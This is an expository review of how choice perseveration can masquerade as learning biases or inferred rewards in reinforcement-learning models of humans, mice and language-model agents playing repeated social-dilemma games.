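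The first tests used simulated learners. Learners with equal learning rates of 0.5 and a trace with κ = 1.5 appeared biased towards good news when the fitted model had no trace. Learners with rates of 0.5 and 0.2 and no trace appeared persistent when the model allowed only one learning rate. Fitting a hybrid model with a trace and two learning rates identified the right process in each case.

Sugawara and Katahira then ran an online experiment in which 143 people made 384 choices each. In half the trials people saw only the payoff of the option they chose, and in the other half they saw both payoffs. In some pairs both options paid equally often, in some one option paid 25% of the time and the other 75%, and in some the two options swapped payoff rates halfway through. The researchers also refitted the 2017 data and an earlier study by Yael Niv and co-authors (2012), in which people had seemed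 to learn more from bad news. The table shows whether a bias appeared under each model. The p-value is the chance of estimating a bias at least that large if there were no bias.

| Data | No trace | Last choice only | Gradual trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, one payoff shown (143 people) | yes, p < 0.001 | yes, p = 0.03 | no, p = 0.59 |
| Online, both payoffs shown (143 people) | yes, p < 0.001 | yes, p < 0.001 | no, p = 0.36 |
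| 2017 study, one payoff shown (20 people) | yes, p = 0.03 | no, p = 0.19 | no, p = 0.88 |
| 2017 study, both payoffs shown (20 people) | yes, p < 0.001 | yes, p < 0.001 | weaker, p = 0.03 |
| 2012 study (16 people) | towards bad news, p = 0.008 | the same, p = 0.008 | the same, p = 0.012 |

A term for only the last choice therefore wasn't enough. If someone's habit depends on her last five choices but the model includes only the most recent one, the fitted learning rates will differ to account for some of the repetition caused by the other four. In the 2012 data, κ was close to zero and the bias towards bad news remained. Sugawara and Katahira suggest that this experiment's forced choices, where people had to take a given option, may have weakened any habit.

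Stefano Palminteri replied in *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023). He refitted data from 363 people and 126,192 trials, taken from nine experiments in four papers, including work that had questioned the bias. Adding a gradual trace to the model significantly reduced the bias, but it remained when he pooled the experiments and differed significantly from zero in most of them. So he and his critics agree that earlier studies exaggerated the bias, but disagree about whether any remains once the model includes a trace.

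Both sides relied on a hybrid model to separate the two processes. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025), in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration*, found that this model can produce a false bias. For each person in ten experiments, they fitted a model with equal learning rates and a trace, then used it to simulate new data. The simulated data had no bias by construction, but fitting the hybrid model to them still produced one in nearly every experiment.

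Part of the problem is that researchers usually fit the model with a prior that expects κ to be near zero. This lowers the estimate of κ, and the fit attributes the leftover repetition to the learning rates. Dropping the prior helps, but estimates from short records are still biased. In one common design, the false bias disappeared only after about 7,000 trials per person without the prior, or about 100,000 with it. Palminteri's data contain about 350 per person. As with the margarine households, recruiting more people doesn't help, because the error arises in each person's record.

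Researchers often check such a model by *parameter recovery*, in which they simulate data with known parameters and see whether fitting returns them. In Sugawara and Katahira's check, the correlations between true and estimated values ranged from 0.75 to 0.98. These correlations suggest that the estimates rank people fairly well on a trait, but they don't rule out bias, because estimates that are all too high by the same amount still correlate perfectly with the true values.

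Vidal-Perez and colleagues therefore compare the bias in the real data with the false bias in their simulations. Five of the ten experiments passed this test with the bias measured as α₊ − α₋, and four passed with this difference divided by the sum of the two rates. The pooled data passed on both measures (p < 0.001). On this evidence, people probably learn somewhat more from outcomes that support their choices, but a single experiment of the usual length can't reliably show whether they do.

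### Tests that don't depend on the fitted model

Researchers have also looked for behaviour that only a learning bias could produce. Two candidates are a strong preference between options that are rewarded equally often, and slowness to switch after the better option changes. In simulations by Vidal-Perez and colleagues, a choice trace produced both. They also argue that persistence undermines or limits regression tests like Katahira's.

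A choice between a safe payment and a gamble with the same average payoff is more informative. Someone who overweights wins will come to prefer the gamble, while a trace pushes choices toward the safe payment. But in simulations, the preference for the gamble appeared only when the bias was larger than about 0.1, the typical value in real people, and a trace can also hide this preference.

*Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias* reports four experiments in which the bias appeared when people chose freely but not when the experimenter chose for them. We would expect this result if people defend their own decisions, but also if only free choices add to the trace and the model leaves the trace out.

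Another complication is that subjects may be repeating a movement rather than a choice. *Decoupling Choice from Motor Response Reduces Choice-History Effects* reports that the influence of past choices almost disappeared when experimenters changed a visual task so that macaques could no longer plan a movement as soon as they made a choice. The macaques in the original task tended to switch after a reward, so the result may not extend to habits of repetition.

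The physical setting affects people's choices too. Huang, Xu and Wilson (2026), in *Sensorimotor features of a reversal learning task bias decision behavior*, had 90 students make the same kind of choice in two ways, by reaching for a laptop while seated or by walking across to one. Students who walked first repeated their choices more often when they switched to reaching, though they were no more accurate. Students who started with reaching, the easier version, showed no significant difference. People who repeated a lot in one setting also did so in the other, so the tendency to repeat is a stable trait, but κ from one laboratory may not carry over to another. The students who walked first also gave more weight to recent wins when reaching, so a change in the stay rate isn't necessarily a change in habit.

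### Gamblers and patients

It matters for treatment whether a gambler keeps playing because wins affect him more than losses or out of habit. *Individuals with problem gambling and obsessive-compulsive disorder learn through distinct reinforcement mechanisms* (Suzuki, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 17 problem gamblers, 29 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder and 34 healthy volunteers.

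In trials where people could win points, a model with two learning rates fitted all three groups best. The gamblers and the people with obsessive-compulsive disorder both learned less from worse-than-expected outcomes than the volunteers did, and the gamblers also learned more from better-than-expected ones. In trials where people could lose points, the best model had a single learning rate and a bonus for repeating the last choice, which was about the same size in each group.

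Suzuki and colleagues also considered a combined model with two learning rates and the bonus. To check whether they could detect it, they tested *model recovery*, in which researchers simulate data from each model, fit all the models to those data and count how often the true one is selected. When the combined model had generated the data, it was selected with probability 0.47, and the simpler model with one learning rate and a bonus with probability 0.37. They therefore left the combined model out of their main comparison, but they report that including it didn't change the differences between the groups.

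Leaving it out avoids a choice that the data can't support, but doesn't make it less likely that people do both. The bonus also covered only the last choice, which Sugawara and Katahira had found insufficient. Some of the gamblers' apparent optimism could therefore be a habit that builds up over many choices.

Brain scans partly support the learning account. Positive prediction errors were more strongly related to activity in the anterior insula in the gamblers than in the volunteers. But the researchers had to calculate those prediction errors from a fitted learning model, so the scans are not fully independent evidence that the model is right.

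### Habits without values

So far the choice trace has been a correction to a theory of reward learning. *Habits without values* (Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig, 2019) gives it a larger role. Many neuroscientists had modelled a habit as a stored Q-value, which an animal learns from past rewards and then uses without thinking about the outcome. The paper proposes instead that habits contain no values. In its model, a goal-directed system chooses actions for their outcomes, and a habit system strengthens the tendency to repeat whatever action the animal takes.

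The classic evidence for habits is compatible with both views. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then spoils its appetite for that food, for example by making it ill after a meal. When the rat is next given the lever, without food, it presses less if it has had little training but often keeps pressing if it has had a lot. A stored value would explain the continued pressing, because the rat hasn't yet pressed the lever and received food it dislikes, and so would a trace, because the trace never depended on the food.

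The second view makes it harder for an analyst to recover a reward function. A stored value records what the lever used to be worth to the rat, whereas a trace records only what the rat did. To infer reward from a trace, the analyst has to assume that the goal-directed system was selecting rewarding actions when the habit began.

*A reinforcement learning model with choice traces for a progressive ratio schedule* (Ihara, Shikano and colleagues, 2024) tested related models on mice that had to press a lever more and more times for each food pellet. The mice could also press a useless lever or check the food tray. The researchers compared the models by the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that includes a penalty for each parameter. Lower scores are better. Models with one or two learning rates and no choice trace scored 1,020 on average. A model with both learning and a trace scored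 790, and one with a trace but no learning scored 798.

The last model isn't quite free of values, because it let each mouse start with fixed preferences from earlier training. The largest effect of the traces was to make a mouse less likely to check the food tray again after a recent check, so they captured more than repetition.

The mice's choices barely distinguished the two best models, but dopamine measurements helped. The prediction error, or surprise, at an empty tray should shrink if mice learn during the session and stay the same size if their values are fixed. Ihara and colleagues found that the dopamine response to an empty tray in the ventral striatum gradually shrank, as the learning model had predicted. The mice were therefore probably learning something about the tray, although this doesn't prove that the learning guided their choices.

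Anne Collins (2025) made a similar case for people in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account of human reward-based learning*. She reanalysed seven data sets from 594 people who had to learn which key to press for each of several pictures. A combination of short-lived working memory and a slow, habit-like process best explained their choices, and neither was a form of ordinary reward learning.

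A habit that ignores reward can still help a person improve. Suppose a person chooses among three keys and remembers the right one on 60% of trials. On the rest, she follows a habit that copies how often she pressed each key in the previous block. In the first block the habit is a pure guess, so she is right on 0.6 + 0.4 × 1/3 = 73% of trials. In the second block the habit is right 73% of the time, which raises her overall accuracy to 89%, and in the third she reaches 96%. An analyst would probably mistake the habit's steady improvement for a gradual response to reward.

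This account works best when each picture has one right key and the feedback is reliable. In a bandit task where the better option fails a quarter of the time, remembering the last outcome is much less useful. Sugawara and Katahira found that the best-fitting models all included value learning as well as the trace, but they didn't test a model without value learning. So the bandit data show that people repeat their choices, but don't show whether slow reward learning is also needed.

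### Why repeat at all?

In *Origin of perseveration in the trade-off between reward and complexity*, Samuel Gershman (2020) proposed that agents persist in their choices because doing so saves memory. A policy that responds differently to every situation takes more memory than one that mostly does the same thing. Gershman measured a policy's complexity by the average KL divergence between the choice probabilities in each state and the agent's overall choice frequencies. An agent that maximises reward minus 1/λ times this complexity follows the default-policy formula from earlier, with its own overall frequencies as the default. Researchers call the idea *policy compression*.

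Suppose that a blue light means A pays 1 more than B, a red light means B pays 1 more than A, and the light is blue on 80% of trials. With λ = 2, an ordinary Boltzmann-rational agent would choose A on 12% of red trials. The agent that tries to keep complexity low does best by choosing A on 89% of all trials. It chooses A on 53% of red trials, so it seems to slightly prefer the worse option.

Gershman reported that people in two data sets came close to the best available trade-off, and that a bias equal to the log of past frequency described their persistence well. If he is right, κ measures a tendency that benefits the agent, because repetition saves effort. But we still have to decide whether to count that saving as part of the reward, which is the same problem as with the employees' paperwork.

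A learning bias might also be useful. In *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024) simulated populations of 1,000 bandit players over 200 generations. The least accurate players left no descendants and the most accurate left two. In a typical environment with random starting parameters, all 100 populations evolved a bias towards good news, but only 36 evolved a positive κ. When both options paid often, 64% of populations evolved a bias towards bad news instead, because bad news was then rare and worth noticing.

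Hoxha and colleagues selected players only for accuracy, so their simulation left out the penalty for complexity that explains persistence in Gershman's theory. The simulation makes a learning bias more plausible but provides little evidence against habits.

Repetition may also change what people like. Sugawara and Katahira (2022), in *Choice perseverance underlies pursuing a hard-to-get target in an avatar choice task*, asked 148 people to choose repeatedly between animated characters and try to win their affection. In some pairs, whichever character a person chose first smiled only 10% of the time after that, while the other smiled 50% of the time. Some people kept choosing the one that smiled less, and in the fitted models, a larger κ accounted for this.

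These people also rated the unfriendly character as more attractive after the task than before, while the others showed no such increase. If repetition caused the change, a choice that began as a habit had become a preference by the end of the experiment, and an analyst who removed κ from the reward would miss that preference. But people gave ratings only before and after the task, so we can't rule out that some grew fond of the character for another reason and kept choosing it because of that.

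### A known mixture of reward and repetition

*Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations* (Xie, 2026) tests several methods of analysis on simulated subjects with a known mixture of reward and habit.

In the main task, each simulated subject makes 200 choices among four options whose payoffs drift between 0 and 100. She learns values by Q-learning and scores each option as

w · (Q − average Q) / 14.8 + (1 − w) · s · (1 for the last choice, 0 otherwise)

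The weight on reward, w, ranges from 0 to 1. Half of the subjects have s = +1 and like to repeat their last choice, while the other half have s = −1 and avoid it. On 90% of trials a subject takes the highest-scoring option, and on the rest the choice is random.

Xie tried to recover the weight w from 150 choices per subject, using the correct model. This often failed when w was low. When the true w was 0.1, the values that fitted a subject almost equally well covered an average range of 0.44, compared with less than 0.09 when it was 0.5 or more.

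By the formula, a repeater with w = 0.1 leaves her last option only if another is better by more than 14.8 × 0.9/0.1, or about 133 points. Payoffs never exceed 100, so she never switches except in her random choices. The same is true at any weight below about 0.13, so all of these weights produce exactly the same choices. Values rarely differ by anything close to 100 points, so larger weights can also be hard to rule out.

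Simple averages can mislead. At w = 0.1, the pooled data showed people repeating a choice less often after a high payoff, the opposite of what one would expect from people who respond to reward. The repeaters stayed with their last option on 92.5% of trials and the switchers on 2.5%. Switchers earned more because they moved to the best of the other three options, while repeaters kept the option they already had. Pooling the two groups therefore made high payoffs appear to lead to switching.

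Suppose that switchers get a high payoff on 60% of trials and repeaters on 50%. Switchers then receive a disproportionate share of the high payoffs, so the pooled stay rate is 43% after a high payoff and 53% after a low one. An analyst who pooled the two groups might wrongly infer that people are averse to reward, when the pattern comes from combining subjects with real but opposite habits. In the margarine example, differences between households instead created a false appearance of habit.

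Xie also tested a newer approach, in which researchers train a neural network to predict choices and then remove or replace the rewards in its input. If its predictions hardly change, they may conclude that the people who made the choices relied little on reward. Xie trained a Transformer and a small recurrent network called a GRU, and fine-tuned the language model LLaMA on the choices. Xie then replaced each subject's sequence of rewards with another subject's and left the recorded choices unchanged.

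The clearest result comes from subjects with w = 1, who have no habit. The table gives the average prediction error, measured in nats as the negative log of the probability that a model assigned to the actual choice. Uniform guessing among four options would score 1.386.

| Model | Error with the true rewards | Increase with replaced rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The generator itself | 0.356 | 2.067 |
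| GRU | 0.412 | 0.458 |
| LLaMA | 0.392 | 0.194 |
| Transformer | 0.463 | 0.084 |

The probability that the generator typically assigned to the actual choice fell from 70% to 9%, while LLaMA's fell only from 68% to 56%. Although LLaMA had predicted almost as well as the generator, an analyst who judged these subjects by LLaMA's response would greatly underestimate how much reward mattered to them.

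The networks could do this because past choices contain information about past rewards, as they did for the fishing crews. A subject who has stayed with one option for ten trials has probably been earning well there. Even a version of LLaMA that Xie trained without any rewards had an error of only 0.475.

Better prediction didn't always come with a more realistic response. A plain Q-learning model predicted these subjects worse than any of the networks, with an error of 0.556, but its probabilities changed more like the generator's. In a second task, where subjects searched a grid for good payoffs, LLaMA predicted better than the plain model and also responded more realistically.

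Replacing recorded rewards is also different from changing what a living subject receives, because she would have made other choices if her rewards had been different. The size of the effect depends on the replacement. In a separate set of simulated subjects with w = 1, substituting another subject's rewards increased the generator's error by 2.060 nats, while substituting a constant reward of 50 increased it by 1.043 nats.

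## Mice in a maze

In a bandit task, the researcher knows what the subject can earn, but a mouse wandering freely through a labyrinth may be looking for water, a way out or nothing in particular, and it may change its goal many times an hour. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to infer such goals from the paths of ten thirsty mice. Each mouse spent seven hours in a dark labyrinth, where a port at one dead end gave water at most once every 90 seconds.

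A single reward for each place describes these mice badly, because the same mouse heads for the port at one moment and away from it the next. The SWIRL model (short for switching IRL) accounts for this by letting the mouse switch between goals and letting the reward for being in a place depend on where the mouse was before.

### Hidden modes and remembered places

The labyrinth branches like a tree, with 127 nodes, 64 of them dead ends. At any moment the mouse is in one of a few hidden *modes*. Each mode has its own reward function, which the mouse pursues as a Boltzmann-rational planner with γ = 0.95. The chance of switching modes depends on the current mode and node. Ke and colleagues give thirst as the reason, since a mouse beside the port has probably just drunk, while one far away may be getting thirsty again.

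The reward depends on the last L nodes, so with L = 2 it has the form r(s, s⁻), where s is the current node and s⁻ is the previous one.

The analyst knows neither the modes nor the rewards, so a program alternates between estimating the two. It starts with a guess at the rewards and works out how a planner would move in each mode. It then calculates the probability that the mouse was in each mode at each step. Suppose the program gives water mode an 80% chance before a junction, and the mouse turns towards the port. If mice make that turn 90% of the time in water mode and 10% of the time otherwise, the chance of water mode rises to 97%. The full calculation also uses later moves. The program then adjusts each mode's reward to make the moves it has assigned to that mode more likely, and repeats the process. This typically takes 50 to 100 rounds.

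Ke and colleagues cut the recordings into 238 sequences of 500 steps and fitted the model to 80% of them. They chose three modes, which they called water, home and explore. Water mode had a high reward at the port and home mode had one at the entrance, although the model was not given either location. Both additions, location-dependent switching and a reward with L = 2, improved the model's predictions of the remaining 20%.

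The published comparison shows these likelihoods only as box plots, but *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) reports an average log probability of −0.73 per move for the version with both additions. This corresponds to a typical probability of 48% for the move the mouse made. The paper's own model scored −0.87, or 42%, when it was limited to one reward function and therefore had no memory.

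### What the second place adds

It would be natural to conclude that the mice choose their next move partly by where they have just been, and Ke and colleagues do. But the model with L = 2 can't represent such a mouse within a single mode. If the mouse moves from s to s′, the value of the move is

r(s, s⁻) + γV(s′, s)

The first term is the same for every move available at s, so it cancels. The second term doesn't contain s⁻. A mouse in water mode therefore makes the same choices at a junction whichever passage it came from.

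The second place lets the model reward passages instead of places. With L = 1, arriving at a node is worth the same from every direction. With L = 2, it can be worth more from one neighbour than from another, which lets the model fit almost any set of turning probabilities. In explore mode, for example, the fitted reward was 1.0 for leaving the port and 0.4 for staying there. Ke and colleagues point out that this makes sense, since the port stays dry for 90 seconds after a drink. But a mouse has to leave any dead end to get anywhere else, so it would help to know whether the other 63 dead ends show the same pattern.

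The better evidence of memory comes from an appendix, where models with L = 3 and L = 4 predicted held-out moves even better. With L = 3, the previous node does affect the next move. Ke and colleagues suggest that mice don't know the whole maze and use their recent path as a guide. The 90-second timer might also contribute to the improvement, because a mouse that tracks the time since its last drink would appear to remember its route.

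### A mouse with a habit

Suppose instead that a mouse has a habit of walking on. At each junction it turns back 10% of the time and takes each of the two other passages 45% of the time, regardless of where the water is. An analyst who fits the model with L = 3 and λ = 1 can reproduce these probabilities exactly with a reward of (1/γ) log π for each move, a version of the log-policy reward from the simulated agent. The reward is then −2.42 for turning back and −0.84 for going on. The analyst would probably report that the mouse likes to explore.

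Ke and colleagues assume that the mice act optimally for their internal rewards, which rules out a mouse that runs by habit. They base this assumption on an earlier finding that mice learn the best route to the port within an hour. The finding is good evidence that thirst shaped the route in the first hour. It is weaker evidence about the other six hours, when a frequent route could have become a habit. Moving the port, or letting the mice drink before the session, would show whether they still run to the old dead end.

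The researchers tested whether the program recovers known rewards by simulating 200 paths through a five-by-five grid. The simulated agent alternated between seeking water and going home, and only the full model with L = 2 recovered its rewards accurately. That model still did reasonably well after they scrambled up to 30% of the states and actions in the training data. But every simulated agent planned as the model assumes, and none had habits. Scrambling adds noise, whereas a habit adds a pattern that the program can mistake for reward. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) describes another method for mice and also reports tests in simulated environments with known rewards.

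Brain measurements could provide independent evidence about the inferred rewards. Ke and colleagues applied SWIRL to mice moving around an empty arena. The state was the current type of movement, such as grooming or sniffing, and the action was the next type. They found five modes and compared each mode's rewards with dopamine levels recorded at the time. The correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.48, so at best they support a reward interpretation for some of the modes.

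In this data set, adding the previous state made predictions worse. This isn't evidence against habit, because the researchers had already merged consecutive movements of the same type, which removed all direct repetition. SWIRL also predicted better than a standard model that has modes but no rewards. However, when the reward for every pair of movements is free to vary, the two models can express the same probabilities, so the advantage must come from how the programs fit them. *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior* notes that a model without rewards describes what an animal does but not why. Adding a reward that can fit any behaviour doesn't explain the behaviour either.

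Newer methods let the reward change over time. Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, studied mice learning a labyrinth with cues and inferred how their internal rewards changed as they learned. But habits also grow with practice. If a mouse takes a passage more and more often because it has done so before, the reward inferred for that passage could grow too.

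### How far ahead people look

A short planning horizon can also explain behaviour that looks poorly planned. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) assume that each person has one reward function but looks further ahead in some states than in others. They train several policies on the same reward, each counting rewards explicitly over a different number of steps. A second network mixes the policies, with weights that depend on the current state.

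The researchers tested the method on two computer tasks. In one, 52 people crossed roads on foot within a 30-second limit. In the other, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway. For held-out road layouts and traffic scenarios, the table shows how often people took the action to which a model gave the highest probability.

| Model | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Full planning horizon | 54.9% | 62.9% |
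| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth varies between episodes | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth varies with the state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Varying the depth with the state was 3 to 4 points better than varying it between episodes. Direct imitation (behavioural cloning), which trains a network to predict the action from the state, predicted best in both tasks. On the highway, though, a fixed rule based on the time to collision did equally well.

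The rewards from the new method correlated with those from the full-horizon method at about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 in the overtaking task. Repeated runs of the same method correlate about as closely, so the inferred reward doesn't depend much on the assumed depth. But nobody knows these people's true rewards, and because neither method includes habit, the correlation will still be high if habit distorts both estimates in the same way.

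Short foresight can look like habit in a single situation. Suppose overtaking immediately reduces a driver's reward by 2 units, then adds 0.5 units per second. With λ = 1, a driver who looks two seconds ahead expects a net loss of 1 and overtakes 27% of the time. A driver who looks ten seconds ahead expects a net gain of 3, but if she also has a habit of staying in her lane with κ = 4, she overtakes 27% of the time too.

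Changing the distant payoff would distinguish the habitual driver from the short-sighted one. If the road ahead clears so that overtaking yields one more unit after five seconds, the habitual driver's rate rises to 50%, while the short-sighted driver's stays at 27%. Knowing the last action would also help, because it affects the habitual driver but adds no information about the short-sighted driver once the analyst knows the state.

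Kim and colleagues' model uses only the information about the last action that is contained in the state, so it can't make the second comparison. In the crossing task, the full-horizon model's rate of standing still was 15.5 percentage points too low, and the new model reduced this gap to 4.9 points. Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement to bounded foresight, but a reluctance to start walking might explain some of it equally well.

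The inferred depth is also a loose measure of foresight. Each policy has a *critic*, a network that estimates the value of everything beyond its horizon. If the critics were exact, all the policies would learn from the same expected values and end up alike, so the differences between depths depend on the critics' errors. Kim and colleagues call the depth a proxy and suggest testing it by putting people under time pressure. Correlations between depth and questionnaire results are mixed so far. More impulsive people shifted to greater depths near other cars on the highway (a correlation of 0.42 after controlling for score), but in the crossing task the correlation was weaker and negative (−0.25, p = 0.08).

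### Copying the last action

A model with a memory can also learn a habit that the demonstrator doesn't have. Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light while a camera records ten frames a second. In 299 of the 300 frames, the car is still stationary one frame later. A learner that receives the car's recent speed can therefore be right 99.7% of the time by predicting that a stationary car will remain stationary, without using the traffic light. When this learner drives, it may stop at the first red light and not move again, even after the light turns green.

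Imitation researchers have described several versions of this problem. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine gave the example of a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. An imitator that sees the light may learn to brake because the light is on, and so drive worse than one that cannot see it. They trained policies for many possible sets of causes, then chose between them by asking an expert or letting the imitator act. Codevilla and co-authors (2019) found that simulated cars often failed to start again after stopping, which they called the inertia problem. They also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the camera image, so that it had to use the scene. Wen and co-authors (2020) called such learners copycats, and trained a network to discard information about the previous action unless it helped to predict the next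 one.

The best remedy now seems to depend on the type of policy. Torne and co-authors (2025) reported that recent diffusion policies, which generate sequences of actions by gradually removing noise, often make too little use of past actions, rather than too much. They therefore trained these policies to predict past actions along with future ones.

Sheng and colleagues replaced SWIRL's fixed window with a recurrent network, which can in principle retain information about the whole path. They first tested it on a simulated agent that became more likely to abandon its goal each time it hit a barrier. Their model recovered the value of abandoning the goal more accurately than a model with one reward function (an average error of 5.60 against 6.74), but it was slightly less accurate for the original goal (2.40 against 2.06).

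On the mouse data, the method scored −0.65 per move, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. But at each step the network uses the mouse's current node and move to weight the possible goals. Unless the researchers delayed this input when they calculated the score, the network had already received the move it was helping to predict. With one goal that always leads left and another that always leads right, it could then score perfectly by picking the goal that matched the move. The score kept rising as the researchers allowed more goals, reaching −0.52 with six. This problem could explain the rise, but so could real differences between goals.

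Letting a model act on its own is a better check, because it has no demonstrator to copy. When Kim and colleagues did this with their models of drivers, the foresight model came closer than direct imitation to matching how often each person overtook every car, with an average gap of 11.9 percentage points against 14.1, even though direct imitation had predicted single actions best. Jha and colleagues also ran their models, and the simulated mice reproduced key features of real performance. This kind of test can expose a learner that stops at a red light forever, but it can't distinguish a habit of walking on from a reward for walking on.

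## Language-model agents in repeated games

Unlike a mouse, a language model can play the same game ten times from the same starting point with no memory of the earlier attempts, and researchers can tell it what to value before it begins. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, used both advantages when they inferred what three language models value from the models' choices, while allowing for a tendency to repeat earlier choices.

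The models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, each played against a scripted partner for one to five rounds. In every round, both players receive ten tokens and choose a number from 0 to 10. In the public goods game, the number is a contribution that costs the giver and benefits the partner. In the collective-risk game, both players may lose tokens if their contributions fall short of a threshold. In the common-pool game, the number is the effort a player puts into harvesting a shared stock, which can collapse. Each game also has an environmental outcome, which never counts towards the tokens.

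### The reward and the choice rule

Abels and colleagues call their model the Preference-Behavior Model. Its reward function is

U = (1/10) · [ w₁((1 − φ)X + φY) − w₂|X − Y| + w₃E ]

X is the agent's total tokens, Y is its partner's total tokens, and E is the environmental outcome. The altruism share φ, between 0 and 1, divides the material weight w₁ between the two players. The inequality weight w₂ is negative if the agent likes a gap in payoffs.

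The weights must satisfy w₁ + |w₂| + w₃ = 1, which fixes their scale, since choices determine only the product λ × w. The ratio w₃/w₁, which is the number of tokens the agent would give up for one environmental unit, doesn't depend on this convention, but the fitted λ does. An agent with w₁ = 0.2 needs five times the λ of an agent with w₁ = 1 to respond equally sharply to a token, so comparing their λs doesn't show which one chooses more carefully.

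To get from rewards to choices, the model first gives each action a value:

Q(s,a) = E[ ΔU + γ max Q(s′,b) ]

Here ΔU is the change in U during the round, and the maximum runs over next round's actions b. With probability ω, the agent plans only one step ahead and uses E[ΔU] instead. In both cases it chooses by the Boltzmann formula, with κ added to the exponent of the action it took last time. In the first round there is no last action, so κ has no effect. The model also allows for *lapses*, in which the agent picks a number at random. With a lapse probability of ε and eleven actions, the full rule is

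P(a|s) = (1 − ε)[ (1 − ω) P_full(a|s) + ω P_one(a|s) ] + ε/11

The agent doesn't foresee its own repetition, because κ is not part of Q. Suppose there are two rounds and two options, A and B. On the logit scale, A is better by 1 in the first round, B is better by 3 in the second, and κ = 4. The agent favours A at first because it expects to switch, but once it has chosen A, it repeats that choice with probability 73%. If it had foreseen this, it would have preferred to start with B. An agent with a real switching cost of 4 would also prefer to start with B, because choosing B twice earns 3 and choosing A twice earns only 1. The switching cost and the unforeseen habit give the same odds in the final round but different first choices. Abels and colleagues fit only the unforeseen habit.

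### Scenarios that separate motives

An agent that contributes nothing to a public good may be selfish or have another motive. Abels and colleagues therefore varied the scenarios so that different motives would favour different actions.

Suppose that each token contributed returns 0.6 tokens to the giver and 0.8 to the partner. The agent then loses 0.4 tokens for each one it contributes. If it cares only about tokens, with weight φ on its partner's and 1 − φ on its own, it contributes when 0.8φ > 0.4(1 − φ), or φ > 1/3. This threshold changes with the returns. Contributions help the environment in some scenarios and harm it in others. A selfish agent never contributes, while an agent that cares only about the environment contributes everything when contributions help and nothing when they harm. The researchers also varied the players' starting wealth, their relative returns, the size of the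 environmental effect and the partner's rule, which they disclosed in the prompt.

They drew 500 scenarios for each game, ran 100 of them ten times and ran the other 400 once, giving up to 1,400 plays of each game by each model under each set of instructions. The repeated runs help to estimate λ and ε because they show how much a model's choices vary under identical conditions. Some of that variation comes from the *generation temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its words. Lowering it would probably raise the fitted λ without changing what the model values.

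The researchers estimated all the parameters together by Bayesian inference. They started with a *prior*, a distribution over possible parameter values that favoured far-sighted, consistent agents and centred κ on zero, and used the choices to update it to a *posterior*. They averaged over every plausible combination of κ and the other behavioural parameters to get a range for the weights.

### Repetition that looks like preference

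In the first round, an agent has no earlier choice to influence it, a situation absent from the supermarket data. If games of each length are equally common, first-round choices make up a third of all decisions. Because κ does not affect these choices, they reveal the weights on their own, much as the forced choice did at Handel's firm.

Even so, the estimates of habit and preference can be negatively correlated in the posterior. Suppose an agent's first-round log odds of contributing nothing rather than 5 are estimated at 1.0, with a standard error of 0.2. In later rounds its previous contribution was always zero, and its log odds of contributing zero again are estimated at 3.0, with almost no error. If the payoffs haven't changed, the estimate of its habit strength, κ, is 2.0, also with a standard error of 0.2. The errors in preference and habit are perfectly negatively correlated, so if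 the agent's preference for keeping its tokens is 0.2 stronger than estimated, its habit is 0.2 weaker.

The partner's rule can also make habit hard to distinguish from a dislike of inequality. Some partners copy whatever the agent did in the previous round. With equal returns and no initial gap, an agent that dislikes inequality can keep the payoffs equal by contributing as much as its partner. If it gave 5 last time, the partner now gives 5, so the agent gives 5 again, just as it would out of habit. To separate the two explanations, the analyst needs other scenarios, such as ones where the agent starts 10 tokens ahead and has to change its contribution to close the gap.

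First-round choices also don't reveal an existing default. A language model might favour the number 5 in any question that offers 0 to 10. The choice rule has no term for this, because κ applies only after an earlier choice and the rule spreads lapses evenly over all eleven numbers. The fit would have to account for this preference through the reward weights or a lower λ.

It is unclear how much repetition the models showed, because Abels and colleagues publish no fitted values of κ and no comparison that removes only κ. One of their tests removes limited planning, discounting, imprecision, repetition and lapses together, and predictions on new scenarios get worse, so at least one of the five matters. The researchers acknowledge that estimating preferences and decision-making jointly doesn't guarantee a unique separation between them.

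A direct test of κ would be easy to run on a language model, because the prompt reports both players' choices after each round. In the final round against a partner who always makes the same choice, the agent's previous contribution to a public good affects the payoffs only through the gap between the players' totals. A researcher could change the previous choice in the record, adjust the starting wealth to keep the gap the same, and see whether the next choice changes. Like the coin toss for the commuter's road, this test needs no model of tastes. It still wouldn't show whether the model repeats its choices out of habit or because it values consistency.

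### Instructions, questionnaires and play

Abels and colleagues wrote 24 *personas*, short instructions that describe what the agent should care about. Under one persona, for example, the agent should care only about the environment, and under another it should care equally about its own tokens and its partner's. Under a third it should care about nothing, so only 23 personas have target weights. They also included a control condition with no persona.

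The estimated weights followed the targets fairly closely. Pooled over all four preference parameters, the correlation was 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game and 0.87 in the common-pool game. The models also took 15 one-shot tests of the kind economists use on people, such as dividing tokens with a stranger or giving up tokens for an environmental cause, and the correlation there was 0.83.

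Correlations can be high even when particular weights have large errors, as happened with the bandit players. The table shows averages over the models, and the results for the games are also averaged over all three games.

| What the instruction specifies | Target | Estimate from games | Estimate from one-shot tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about others' tokens, not its own (φ) | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
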